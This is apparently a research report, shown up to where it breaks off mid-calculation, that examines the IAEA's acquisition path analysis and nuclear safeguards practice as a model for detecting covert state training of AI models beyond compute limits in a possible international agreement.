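# IAEA Acquisition Path Analysis as a Model for Mapping Routes to Covert AI Training

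## Nuclear safeguards and the problem of secret AI training

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use, uses acquisition path analysis to plan its inspections. Its analysts list the technically plausible paths, or complete sequences of steps, by which a particular state could obtain material for a nuclear weapon, and inspectors focus on detecting those steps. This planning considers the state as a whole, an approach that took hold after 1991, when the agency learned that Iraq had been running a weapons programme its inspectors had never seen. An agreement to limit the training of powerful AI models would face the same difficulty, because a government could report some of its computing and hide the rest.

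### What safeguards check

The IAEA calls its checks safeguards. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), they are meant to verify the undertakings states have given, and they provide "credible" assurance because absolute assurance is impossible.

Most of those undertakings come from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. Every party without nuclear weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which places all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities under IAEA safeguards. Older agreements, usually required by the supplying country, covered only particular reactors, fuel or equipment.

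*The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) describes how safeguards work. The state reports what material it holds and where, and provides design information for each facility. Inspectors count, weigh and sample the material at agreed points and calculate how much is unaccounted for. Seals and cameras help to show that nobody has touched it between visits. The formal aim is to detect in good time the diversion of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a bomb becomes possible (8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium). Diversion means removing declared material from where it is supposed to be. A state can also misuse a declared facility, for instance by putting undeclared uranium into a reactor to make plutonium. The IAEA does not have to prove that missing material went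 into a weapon, because the agreements also cover diversion "for purposes unknown".

Under such an agreement, routine inspections cover only the agreed strategic points. A special inspection can go further, even to a place the state never declared, but only after consultations with that state. Before 1992, the agency had formally invoked this power only three times, always at declared locations.

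### Iraq and the test of completeness

For its first two decades of comprehensive safeguards, the IAEA worked facility by facility. Carlson and colleagues recount that the agency had considered the possibility of a wholly secret programme, with no flow of material to or from declared sites, and had concluded that inspectors would have nothing to observe. There was also political opposition to broader inspections. One text they quote dismissed the idea of "a kind of international police organization with inspectors roaming around in sovereign States". The assumption was that if a government's own intelligence service found something, that government would tell the IAEA.

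Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement throughout its covert nuclear weapons programme. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations Security Council gave the IAEA sweeping access to the country, and inspectors found work on four methods of enriching uranium as well as laboratory-scale separation of plutonium. Mayhew (2021), in *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today*, cites an estimate that the programme could have produced a weapon by autumn 1993. In its public statement for 1990, the agency had reported no sign of diversion, in wording that had barely changed since 1979. In its statement for 1991, it conceded that violations could escape detection, "particularly at non-declared facilities".

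The agency now had to establish that a state's declaration was both correct, meaning that all the declared material was there, and complete, meaning that the state had declared everything it should have. Checking declared material can also indicate that a declaration is incomplete, as soon happened with North Korea. Checks on its first declaration in 1992 indicated that it had reprocessed more fuel than it admitted. The IAEA asked for a special inspection the following year, and North Korea refused.

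Mayhew argues that the IAEA already had the authority to look for undeclared material, since the agreements refer to "all" material, and that its narrow focus on declared material had been a matter of practice. Others trace that focus to the agreements themselves, whose detailed procedures deal with declared facilities. The agency's Board of Governors settled the legal point in February 1992 by affirming that comprehensive agreements extend to undeclared material, but this did not give inspectors many tools to look for it.

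A reform effort called Programme 93+2 gave inspectors better tools. Some, such as environmental sampling at declared facilities and unannounced inspections, needed no new legal authority. The rest went into the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997. A state that adopts an additional protocol reports far more about its nuclear plans, manufacturing and trade, and lets inspectors into nuclear-related locations beyond its declared facilities. By May 2020, 136 states had one in force. The IAEA can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities, only if the state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol. Even with this wider access, reaching that conclusion for the first time takes between four and ten years, and sometimes longer, according to Mayhew.

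### How the State-level concept got its name

Judging completeness requires looking at the whole country, and the IAEA developed this approach gradually. It wrote its first evaluation of an individual state in 1995 and drew its first broader conclusion in 1999. In 2001 it began applying a safeguards plan designed specifically for Australia. A framework for "integrated safeguards", which combined the tools of both agreements, followed in March 2002. Officials used several overlapping terms for this approach until the agency's safeguards report for 2004 introduced the "State-level concept", which meant planning safeguards around a state's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole.

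Acquisition path analysis is the part of the concept that turns this general view into tasks for inspectors. The agency derives technical objectives from the paths the analysis lists, and each objective is to detect a particular step, such as the diversion of spent fuel. The IAEA traces such analyses back to the 1980s, so they predate the concept that made them central. Under the concept, inspectors who had carried out a standard list of activities at each type of facility were now to pursue objectives set for the individual state.

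In 2012 some member states objected to the concept and to how the agency had explained it, and two long reports to the Board followed. In the second, in 2014, the agency assured governments that the concept created no new rights or obligations and that path analysis involves no judgement about a state's intentions. The agency continued to extend the concept to more states. Bytchkov and Cooley, in *IAEA Safeguards System*, count 53 states with their own plans in 2014 and 132 by the end of 2019.

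### Training compute and covert training

Developers train an AI model by adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, through a very large number of calculations. Training compute is the total number of those calculations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). People who design AI agreements are interested in training compute because large amounts of it are hard to obtain. The biggest training runs need thousands of specialised chips, plus buildings, cooling and electricity.

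Chips differ in speed, so proposals count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that performs up to 990 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit number format. Covert training means training a model above an agreed limit without declaring it. It could take place in a declared data centre, which would be misuse, or at a hidden site with chips that nobody has declared to the inspectors.

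A detailed draft of such a limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation whose researchers regard superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Their main thresholds are:

| Quantity | Rule in the draft |
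|---|---|
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Prohibited outside monitored facilities |

The ban is strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the open model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit. The cluster rule also covers relatively inexpensive hardware, since 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025.

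Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so they would need about 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years, to reach the ban's limit of 10^24 operations. At half speed, which is more realistic, they would need four years, while a hidden site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would need a little over three weeks. The cluster rule therefore protects the ban well, provided that inspectors can find the larger clusters. It does less for the monitoring threshold, because 16 chips at half speed would pass 10^22 operations in about two weeks.

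The draft therefore depends on knowing where the chips are, which raises the problem of completeness. Its coalition would track newly made chips through the supply chain and search for existing ones using mandatory reporting, intelligence, power data, inspections and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because each of the two leading powers would assume the other was holding chips back. They think large secret state-run AI facilities probably do not exist yet, but warn that governments may build them as they come to see the strategic value of AI.

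No agreement limiting AI training is in force as of December 2026. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, August 2026) discusses a requirement for the US and China to declare large training runs only as a hypothetical, and assumes that both governments would gain more from early warning than from secrecy.

### What others have borrowed from the IAEA

The existing literature partly answers whether a list of routes to covert training would show inspectors where to look and which safeguards they rely on too heavily. Much of it uses the IAEA as an institutional model, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) does, or compares inspection regimes. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, for example, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari draw on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties to ask who should employ the inspectors and how much they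 should monitor remotely.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) gives the closest look at the agency's working methods. Krawec takes 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, looks for an AI counterpart to each, and assesses how feasible the counterpart would be technically, institutionally and politically, and how soon it could exist. Krawec discusses three examples in full. A public database of open-source information on AI rates high because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by developers rates in the middle. An itemised inventory of the hardware in each data centre rates low because a central authority would have to demand it.

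That last tool bears most directly on covert training, so its low rating matters. But the ratings cover whether a tool could be put in place, not what it would catch. A hardware inventory could expose chips missing from a declared data centre, but on its own it would not reveal a hidden site. The IAEA had the same limitation before 1991. Krawec's three examples treat each tool separately and do not place the tools along the steps of a violation.

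Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) come closer to that in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They divide the problem into checking that declared computing follows the rules and checking that no undeclared computing takes place. They then split the second task into accounting for all use of known data centres and making sure that nobody has hidden ones. This second split closely resembles the IAEA's distinction between undeclared activity at declared facilities and undeclared activity elsewhere in the state. For these tasks they propose six layers of verification, from security features inside chips to interviews and national intelligence, and describe the layers as "largely independent". That is hard to judge from a list of layers, because it depends on whether two of them would fail together on the same route.

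Technical work has advanced unevenly on declared and undeclared computing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) adopts the scheme of Baker and colleagues and describes a way to record all traffic in and out of a data centre, so that its operator can later show that the declared work accounts for it. The paper does not cover undeclared computing elsewhere. An earlier survey, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), includes unauthorised data centres. It covers ten verification methods and the ways a state might evade each one.

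Wasil and colleagues start from a verification method and ask how it could fail. Path analysis instead begins with the violation and lists the steps a state would have to take to complete it. Nobody appears to have published such an analysis for AI training.

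## How the IAEA lists the paths to weapons material

For every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a group of IAEA staff lists the paths based on the state's nuclear industry and technical skills. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines the end of a path as one significant quantity of weapons-usable material in metallic form. For states with other types of agreement, the IAEA does a narrower analysis of the items they have placed under safeguards.

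The Safeguards Criteria, the agency's older standard list of inspection activities, also rested on path analysis for each type of facility. But the criteria listed the activities without their objectives. In its 2014 report to the Board, the IAEA acknowledged that inspectors had therefore concentrated more on completing the activities than on achieving their objectives.

### Objectives and kinds of step

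The agency has three generic objectives in every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement: to detect any diversion of declared material, any undeclared production or processing at declared facilities, and any undeclared material or activities in the state as a whole. These objectives follow from the agreement, so they are the same for Japan as for a country with one small reactor. The technical objectives vary with what each state has and can do.

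In most steps on a path, a state diverts declared material, misuses a declared facility, imports material without declaring it, or processes material at a clandestine facility. Diversion falls under the first generic objective, misuse under the second, and undeclared imports and clandestine processing under the third. *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis* (Renda, Kim and colleagues) gives a longer IAEA list that adds domestic production of raw uranium or thorium. This addition is needed because mining and ore processing come before full safeguards procedures begin, which happens only when material is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel.

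Renda and colleagues note that traditional inspections usually cover the first two objectives. The third depends on the wider access an additional protocol gives.

### From capabilities to paths

The group first collects information on the state's past, present and planned fuel cycle, the chain of processes that takes uranium from the mine to the waste store. This information includes declared sites, research, mines, trade in material and equipment, and any anomalies that inspectors have noticed. The group then draws the paths, starting from the declared facilities and adding whatever other processes the state would need to obtain weapons-usable metal. Finally, it assesses whether the state could carry out each step and how long the whole path would take. Analysts can draw the paths by hand, though researchers have also automated the search.

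The group looks up the missing processes in the Physical Model, an internal IAEA encyclopedia of the fuel cycle. *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value to the IAEA Department* (Reed and Feldman, 2021) explains that the encyclopedia has a separate volume for each step of the cycle, with chapters for the different ways of carrying out that step. The enrichment volume, for example, has sections on gas centrifuges and gaseous diffusion. The IAEA drafted the Physical Model in the late 1990s with experts from member states and updated some volumes in the following decade. Without a shared reference, each group might draw the fuel cycle differently, and the agency could not easily show that it treats states consistently.

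The Physical Model covers what is technically feasible for anyone. The group keeps only the paths that are plausible for the state in question, meaning those that could give it at least one significant quantity within five years. The agency's plan for the state has to cover every path the group keeps, but the agency sets no objectives for detecting the steps of a path the group drops.

To apply the five-year test, the group therefore estimates the time needed by comparing each step's difficulty with the state's capabilities. This is fairly simple for diversion, because the material and the buildings already exist and almost any state with a nuclear industry can move radioactive material safely. Misuse is harder to estimate, because some states can modify a plant and others only know how to run it. Almost everything about a clandestine facility is uncertain, including the design, the number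 of staff and how much equipment the state could buy abroad.

### The conversion-plant example

The IAEA illustrates the procedure with a state that has declared two facilities, a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. A conversion plant changes uranium from one chemical form to another, usually as a step in making fuel.

On one path, the state first removes declared uranium from the conversion plant. At a facility it has never declared, it makes this uranium into targets, which are pieces of material designed to be placed in a reactor. The operators of the research reactor then irradiate the targets, and some of the uranium turns into plutonium. Lastly, the state reprocesses the targets, which means separating the plutonium chemically from everything else. The analysts attach an objective to each step:

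| Step | Kind of step | Technical objective | Generic objective it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing uranium from the conversion plant | Diversion | Detect the diversion of declared uranium | Detect diversion of declared material |
| Making targets at an undeclared facility | Clandestine processing | Detect undeclared target manufacture | Detect undeclared material or activities in the state |
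| Irradiating the targets in the declared reactor | Misuse | Detect misuse of the reactor to irradiate undeclared targets | Detect undeclared production at declared facilities |
| Reprocessing the targets in secret | Clandestine processing | Detect undeclared reprocessing | Detect undeclared material or activities in the state |

Inspectors already visit the places where the diversion and the irradiation would happen. They do not know where the other two steps would happen, or whether the buildings for them exist. But the state must complete all four steps, so inspectors who detected the irradiation would have good reason to look for the workshop that made the targets.

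The same process can call for different safeguards depending on where it takes place. In another of the IAEA's examples, a state diverts spent fuel and reprocesses it in a declared research reactor's hot cell, a shielded room for handling radioactive material. This reprocessing misuses a declared facility, and the agency can look for it by inspecting the building and checking its design. The state then converts the plutonium to metal at an unknown location. To detect that step, the agency relies on open-source information and, where it has the right, access to places beyond the declared facilities.

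Even a state with a very small nuclear industry has paths to weapons material that the IAEA can list. The IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) gives the example of a state whose only nuclear facility is a reactor. The state could still divert spent fuel and reprocess it at an undeclared plant, so the agency might take environmental samples at the state's research institutes and follow what they publish. One research reactor can also be the start of several paths, because a state could divert its fresh fuel, the fuel in its core or its spent fuel, or use the reactor to irradiate undeclared targets.

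### Why the list ends at material and leaves out intentions

None of these paths goes as far as a finished bomb, because the IAEA's legal task under a comprehensive agreement is to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Explosives and detonators are outside that scope.

The agency's planning assumptions are another reason to end the paths at weapons material. When the IAEA estimates how quickly a state could turn material into weapon components, it assumes that the state has already made and tested the non-nuclear parts. On that assumption, a state would need seven to ten days to turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into finished components, or one to three months if the plutonium were still in irradiated fuel. Inspectors who waited for signs of weapon-building would have very little time to respond.

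The IAEA says the analysis does not judge a state's intentions. Analysts list a path because the state could follow it, so a country with advanced industry and no interest in nuclear weapons may have a long list. Leaving intentions out lets the IAEA use one method for every state with the same type of agreement, and it keeps political considerations out of the facts the agency uses to plan its work. The IAEA also promises not to use those facts to grade states.

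The analysis leaves out intentions but is still not fully objective. Renda, Kim and Cojazzi (2015) reviewed the proposed methods alongside historical evidence and concluded that assessments of capability and completion time may be less objective than the agency's supporters had suggested. In a later review, Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016) warned that biased time estimates could make safeguards less effective.

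A state's motivation affects how quickly it could complete a path. Renda and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bombs. By one account, the work would have taken nearly two decades in peacetime but took less than half as long because the builders worked faster and carried out several stages at once. Analysts who estimate how long a path would take must therefore make an assumption about how hard the state would try, even if they don't assess whether it would take that path at all.

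### A path that analysts had discounted

A list of paths is useful only if it includes the one a state takes. In 1991, inspectors found that Iraq's enrichment methods included electromagnetic isotope separation, which most specialists had considered obsolete.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the lighter form of uranium that a weapon needs. In the electromagnetic method, operators turn uranium into a beam of charged atoms and send it through a magnetic field, which bends the beam into a circle. If all the atoms have the same charge and energy, the radius *r* of the circle grows with the square root of the mass *m*:

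r ∝ √m, so r₂₃₈ / r₂₃₅ = √(238/235) ≈ 1.006

The heavier uranium-238 atoms follow a circle about 0.6% wider than the uranium-235 atoms do. If the radius is one metre, the two forms are about 13 millimetres apart after half a turn, so operators can collect them separately.

The United States used electromagnetic separation during the Second World War to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then switched to gaseous diffusion, which was cheaper on a large scale. Electromagnetic separation is slow and uses a lot of electricity, so it was poorly suited to making fuel for power stations. Iraq, however, needed tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium for weapons. Much of the technical information had been public for decades, and the machines did not require engineering as precise as a centrifuge's. Analysts had dismissed the method because it was inefficient, which may not matter much to a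 government that wants a few bombs.

The IAEA was not listing paths for whole states at the time, so Iraq was not a failure of the present procedure. Analysts could still make the same mistake in two ways. First, they might not know of a process or might leave it out of their reference works. The Physical Model reduces that risk because it is meant to describe every possible step, including those that no company uses. Second, they might include the process but wrongly decide that the state could not master it within five years.

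The Physical Model helps much less with that second mistake. Renda and colleagues cite a study of American intelligence estimates of foreign nuclear programmes, which found underestimates about as large as the five-year limit. They conclude that a step analysts rule out as too distant may already exist in the state.

### How often safeguards missed undeclared facilities

Iraq was not the only case. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed the public record of nuclear verification and counted seven states that had pursued nuclear weapons while they were non-nuclear-weapon parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. All seven appear in the review's account of safeguards under comprehensive agreements without an additional protocol:

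| State | What happened under the comprehensive agreement alone |
|---|---|
| Iran, Iraq, Libya, Syria | Safeguards missed the construction of secret facilities |
| Yugoslavia | Safeguards missed weapons-related research |
| South Korea | Safeguards missed purchases abroad |
| North Korea | Inspectors found that the state had understated its plutonium production |

Safeguards on declared material did much better. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity from a facility under a comprehensive agreement, although Iraq and Yugoslavia had planned to use safeguarded material. One explanation is that inspections deterred diversion, and governments that wanted a weapon built secret facilities because nobody was looking for them. If so, the clandestine steps on a list matter more as safeguards on the declared steps improve.

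Additional protocols were meant to close this gap, but there is little evidence on whether they do. Baker knew of no state that had tried to build or run a secret fuel-cycle facility while it had a protocol in force. Iran did carry out undeclared activities with nuclear material during such a period, and the agency confirmed this by finding uranium particles at three suspected sites. The absence of known failures is encouraging, but it may only mean that few states have tried, and a programme that stayed secret would not appear in the record.

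The IAEA has also depended heavily on others to tell it where to look. It has investigated undeclared facilities in four states. Baker found that the investigations in Syria, North Korea and Iran began mainly or entirely with information from national intelligence agencies. In Iraq the agency was using exceptional powers from the UN Security Council rather than its usual procedures under a safeguards agreement. Nearly all of this evidence comes from states without an additional protocol, so it does not show how well the newer tools work.

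### Looking for signs of undeclared steps

The agency tries to reduce this dependence by looking for signs of undeclared steps. For each process, the Physical Model lists indicators, or things an observer might notice if a state were using that process. These include specialised and general-purpose equipment, materials, training, research and traces in the environment (Boyer, Disser and colleagues, 2018, *The IAEA's Physical Model*). Analysts compare the indicators with what the state has declared. A purchase that doesn't fit any declared activity may be for a step on one of the listed paths.

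Each indicator is rated strong, medium or weak, but accounts differ on what the rating measures. Renda and colleagues describe a strong indicator as both necessary and sufficient for an activity, and a medium one as necessary only. Reed and Feldman say the rating measures how specific the indicator is to one step. The difference matters because analysts can rule out an activity if they are confident that a necessary indicator is absent, whereas the absence of an indicator that is only specific proves little. For example, a state can make centrifuge rotors from a special steel or from carbon fibre, so a lack of one material does not exclude centrifuges.

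Reed and Feldman propose separate ratings for how necessary an indicator is and how relevant it is to nuclear work in general. Uranium hexafluoride would score low for specificity because several processes use it, but it would interest an inspector wherever it was found.

Reed and Feldman also criticise the Physical Model for concentrating on industrial plants in operation. A secret programme begins earlier, with research, purchases and construction, and may never reach industrial scale. Some of the best early signs would not be present in a working plant. For example, a filament winding machine can make centrifuge parts, but nobody would expect to find one in an enrichment plant. Reed and Feldman would therefore reorganise the indicators by phase, so that analysts could look up what a facility needs before it opens.

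The indicator lists also provide search terms for open-source analysis, which covers scientific papers, news, trade records and commercial satellite images. Searching for a literal translation of "reactor" would miss documents in some languages, where the usual word is closer to the English "pile". For states without an additional protocol, the agency relies mainly on open sources for information on nuclear research and equipment imports, because those states do not have to declare either.

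Open sources are least reliable for clandestine steps, where the agency needs them most. Renda and colleagues note that published research can show what a state knows how to do and trade data can show what it has bought, but that a government can control what its scientists publish and give innocent explanations for its purchases. Satellite images help mainly when analysts already suspect a site. A small enrichment plant or a crude reprocessing plant may be very difficult to recognise from above, particularly before it starts operating.

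## How paths are ranked and inspection effort is set

Inspectors cannot watch every step on every path equally closely. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reported that the IAEA made nearly 3,000 verifications in the field across 191 states in 2025, an average of about 16 per state. The agency therefore ranks its technical objectives, then decides how often (frequency) and how thoroughly (intensity) inspectors should work on each one. At a declared facility, frequency is the number of inspections per year, and intensity is how much the inspectors do on each visit.

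### The fixed numbers of the Safeguards Criteria

Since the late 1980s, the agency has used the Safeguards Criteria to set frequency and intensity for each type of facility and material. Frequency depends partly on a timeliness goal, the period within which inspectors should detect the sudden diversion of a significant quantity. In its 2014 report, the IAEA gave three such goals:

| Type of material | Examples | Timeliness goal |
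|---|---|---|
| Direct-use, unirradiated | Highly enriched uranium, plutonium | One month |
| Direct-use, irradiated | Spent reactor fuel | Three months |
| Indirect-use | Depleted, natural and low-enriched uranium | One year |

Direct-use material can go into a weapon without further enrichment or time in a reactor. It includes the plutonium in spent fuel, but a state would first have to separate that plutonium chemically, so inspectors have more time to notice that fuel is missing.

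Inspection intensity depends on a detection probability, the chance that inspectors would detect the diversion of a given amount of material. The agency uses three levels: high (90%), medium (50%) and low (20%). It chooses the level based on the material and the purpose of the visit, with higher levels for direct-use material. The corresponding non-detection probabilities, written β, are 10%, 50% and 80%.

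Random sampling shows what these percentages mean for an inspector's workload. Suppose a store holds *N* identical containers, and a state would have to empty *d* of them to obtain a significant quantity. If inspectors pick containers at random and always recognise an empty one, the number *n* they must check is approximately:

n ≈ N × (1 − β^(1/d))

If the store has 200 containers with one kilogram of plutonium in each, the state would have to empty eight. Inspectors would need to check 50 containers for a 90% chance of finding at least one empty, 17 for a 50% chance and 6 for a 20% chance. The high level therefore takes about eight times as much work as the low one.

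Meeting the timeliness goals does not guarantee a warning before a weapon exists. A well-prepared state would need seven to ten days to make weapon components from plutonium metal, so it could finish them between two monthly inspections.

The Criteria also rest on the assumption that the agency can never rule out a state's ability to turn diverted material into a weapon. Under the Criteria alone, two countries with the same type of reactor therefore get the same inspections, even if one runs a reprocessing plant and the other has never reprocessed anything. This is easy to defend as equal treatment, but inspectors spend time guarding against diversions that the second country might be unable to exploit for years.

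### Which objectives come first

When the agency writes a plan for a particular state, it gives each technical objective a priority. In its 2014 report, it listed five considerations:

- the state's capability to acquire weapons-usable material through a particular path, for states with a comprehensive safeguards agreement
- the state's capability to divert material or misuse a facility, for states with other types of agreement
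- the stage of the fuel cycle, with priority for material that a state could readily make into weapons
- the agency's ability to address the objective effectively
- the number of paths the objective covers

The two points about capability serve the same purpose under different agreements, so four of the five points apply to a state with a comprehensive agreement.

The number of paths matters because a state may need the same step whichever path it takes. Take a state with a power reactor and a research reactor that has a hot cell. Three of its paths to plutonium metal might be:

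- divert spent fuel, reprocess it at a secret plant and convert the plutonium to metal at a secret workshop
- divert spent fuel, reprocess it in the declared hot cell and convert the plutonium at a secret workshop
- irradiate undeclared targets in the research reactor, reprocess them at a secret plant and convert the plutonium at a secret workshop

Counting the paths that each objective covers gives this ranking:

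| Technical objective | Paths covered | Do inspectors know where to look? |
|---|---|---|
| Detect conversion to metal | 3 | No |
| Detect diversion of spent fuel | 2 | Yes |
| Detect reprocessing at a secret plant | 2 | No |
| Detect reprocessing in the hot cell | 1 | Yes |
| Detect irradiation of undeclared targets | 1 | Yes |

On this count alone, conversion would come first, because an inspectorate that could reliably detect it would cover all three paths. But inspectors don't know where the workshop is, and conversion is the last step, so they would have little time to respond. Detecting diversion of spent fuel would cover fewer paths, but inspectors know exactly which storage ponds to visit. The five considerations include both coverage and the chance of success, but there is no formula for weighing one against the other. The count is simple enough to use for covert training, where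 several routes may also share a step.

Researchers have proposed other rankings. *Developing a Tool for Acquisition Path Analysis and Strategy (TAPAS)* (2018), for example, ranks paths by their attractiveness to the state. Others have developed this idea with game theory.

### From one objective to a year of inspections

The agency next matches each objective with safeguards. For example, to detect the diversion of spent fuel from a declared reactor, it checks the state's material accounts and inspects the fuel. Where possible, it identifies more than one safeguard for each objective, so that it can compare their costs and has an alternative if one proves impractical.

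Some of these alternatives reduce the need for scheduled visits. By the end of 2013, 278 camera and radiation-monitoring systems at 123 facilities were sending data to the agency's headquarters. Operators at some plants also submit operating data to an electronic "mailbox", which time-stamps each entry and prevents anyone from withdrawing it. Inspectors can then arrive at random and compare the plant with a record the operator can no longer change.

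Under the Criteria, the timeliness goal for spent fuel is three months. Cooley and Moran's *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards* explains that a tailored plan can depart from this goal. If the agency has drawn the broader conclusion for a state, it may accept a lower detection probability or a longer detection time for spent fuel. This is because it has more assurance that the state has no secret reprocessing plant, and without reprocessing the fuel is of little use for a weapon. However, if that conclusion is wrong, the agency will have relaxed its checks on spent fuel because of a mistake about reprocessing.

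A state's capabilities can also raise the priority of detecting a particular activity. Cooley and Moran suggest that if a state could build a centrifuge plant, the agency might concentrate more on detecting the production or import of uranium hexafluoride, the material that centrifuges enrich.

The agency then schedules the chosen activities for the calendar year in an annual implementation plan. The state should send its facilities' operating programme well in advance, including the dates of refuelling, maintenance and stocktaking, so that inspectors can time their visits. Afterwards, the agency checks whether the plan was adequate for the objective, whether inspectors carried it out and whether they did so well enough. It can add activities if the results fall short.

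The agency has no list of undeclared sites from which to draw a random sample, so for undeclared steps it has no equivalent of the 90% check on a plutonium store. In 2014 it planned to describe the effort for such steps "in more general terms" and choose specific activities each year, such as studying open sources or visiting locations under an additional protocol. A single path can therefore combine a diversion step that has a stated detection probability with a clandestine step for which inspectors have only a judgement.

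### Six State-specific factors

The agency adjusts its plans using six State-specific factors, which it describes as a complete list:

| Factor | What the agency considers | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards agreement and conclusion | Whether the state has an additional protocol and the broader conclusion | Objectives and available safeguards |
| Fuel cycle and technical capabilities | Facilities, material, research, trade and the ability to build new plants | Paths and priorities |
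| The state's own accounting system | National inspections, quality of measurements and equipment | Opportunities to save effort |
| Safeguards that are practical there | Remote monitoring, unannounced inspections and mailbox declarations | Choice of safeguards and their frequency |
| Cooperation | Timely reports, access, visas and answers to questions | Focus, frequency and intensity of activities |
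| The agency's experience in the state | Power cuts, delayed samples, unresolved anomalies and local security | Choice and conduct of activities |

Cooley and Moran considered giving the factors numerical scores and concluded that the broad characteristics behind them "cannot be meaningfully quantified". Their account of cooperation suggests why. A government may send complete reports on time but be slow to issue visas, and one overall score would hide the difference. Reports may also arrive late because an understaffed office lacks training or because the government does not want to help, and the agency would respond differently in each case. Narrower elements are easier to measure, such as whether a state acknowledges a question within a month and estimates when it will answer.

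The state's accounting system is also hard to score for another reason. A good national inspectorate can save the IAEA work by sharing equipment and training or by inspecting jointly, as already happens in Europe. But the inspectorate usually belongs to the government, so the IAEA must assume it would take part in any diversion the government ordered. Cooley and Moran note that the agency had not found a way to use national inspection records to save effort without weakening safeguards.

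Cooley and Moran also argue that poor cooperation does not change a state's paths, its objectives or their priorities, although the agency may need more inspections to meet those objectives. This separation helps to prevent priorities from becoming a punishment, but it is incomplete because cooperation can affect priorities indirectly. Cooley and Moran attribute the lack of a broader conclusion in a number of states to poor cooperation, and they accept that the conclusion can lower the priority of detecting spent-fuel diversion.

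### Estimating how long a path would take

A state's capability affects the ranking largely through an estimate of how long the state would need to complete each path. The bias that Kim and colleagues, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, warned about could distort this estimate in either direction. If analysts overestimate the time, inspectors may neglect a path that the state could finish quickly. If analysts underestimate it, inspectors may waste effort on a path that the state is still far from completing.

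The researchers used theory and historical evidence to give methodological advice that would make the analysis more consistent. They did not propose replacing the analysts with an automatic method. They described the use of algorithms in place of human judgement as contentious and wanted an assessment based on evidence.

The agency has since standardised part of the estimate. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a project that began in 2019 and led to a revised planning procedure in 2024. Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped the agency define a model undeclared facility, with standard times for processing one significant quantity. They also specified the industry, equipment and knowledge a state would need to build and run such facilities. If a path involves misusing a declared facility, analysts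 now estimate the time from that facility's technical features.

The agency sorts the resulting path lengths into three bands: near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) and long term (five years or more). Because the bands are broad, a small error often leaves a path in the correct band, as when analysts estimate four years for a path that takes three. But if they estimate 30 months for a path that a state could complete in 18, they will put it in the medium-term band instead of the near-term one, and the agency may inspect too little.

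Standard times should stop two groups of analysts from reaching different answers about similar states, but an error in the model facility would now affect every state. The agency reports that the revised procedure gives consistent and reproducible results, but this does not show that the time estimates are accurate.

### Path coverage goals and Pathfinder

The revised procedure also gives the agency a more systematic way to move from paths to inspections. In its 2018 research plan, the IAEA (2018) had included the ability to derive inspection frequency and intensity from performance targets among its 15 most important needs. The procedure now has four stages:

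1. Analysts set a path coverage goal, a required level of detection for each path as a whole. Short paths and paths that involve sensitive material or processes, such as separated plutonium or enrichment, get higher goals.
2. They give the technical objective for each step a performance target, so that the targets together meet the goals for all the paths.
3. They work out the minimum frequency and intensity of safeguards that would meet each target.
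4. They choose the specific activities and combine them where possible, since one inspection can serve several objectives.

The agency has software called Pathfinder for this work. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group responsible for a state uses the software to do the path analysis, apply the coverage goals in a standard way and assign the performance targets. The software then provides the minimum frequencies and intensities. The group still decides which safeguards to use, and its plan goes through several levels of review before the head of the safeguards department approves it.

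The agency keeps its instructions for setting the targets internal, but a simple calculation shows why it can set them lower than the goal for the path. Suppose a path has three steps, and inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting each of the first two and a 20% chance of detecting the third. If the chances are independent, the non-detection probability for the whole path is:

β = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2

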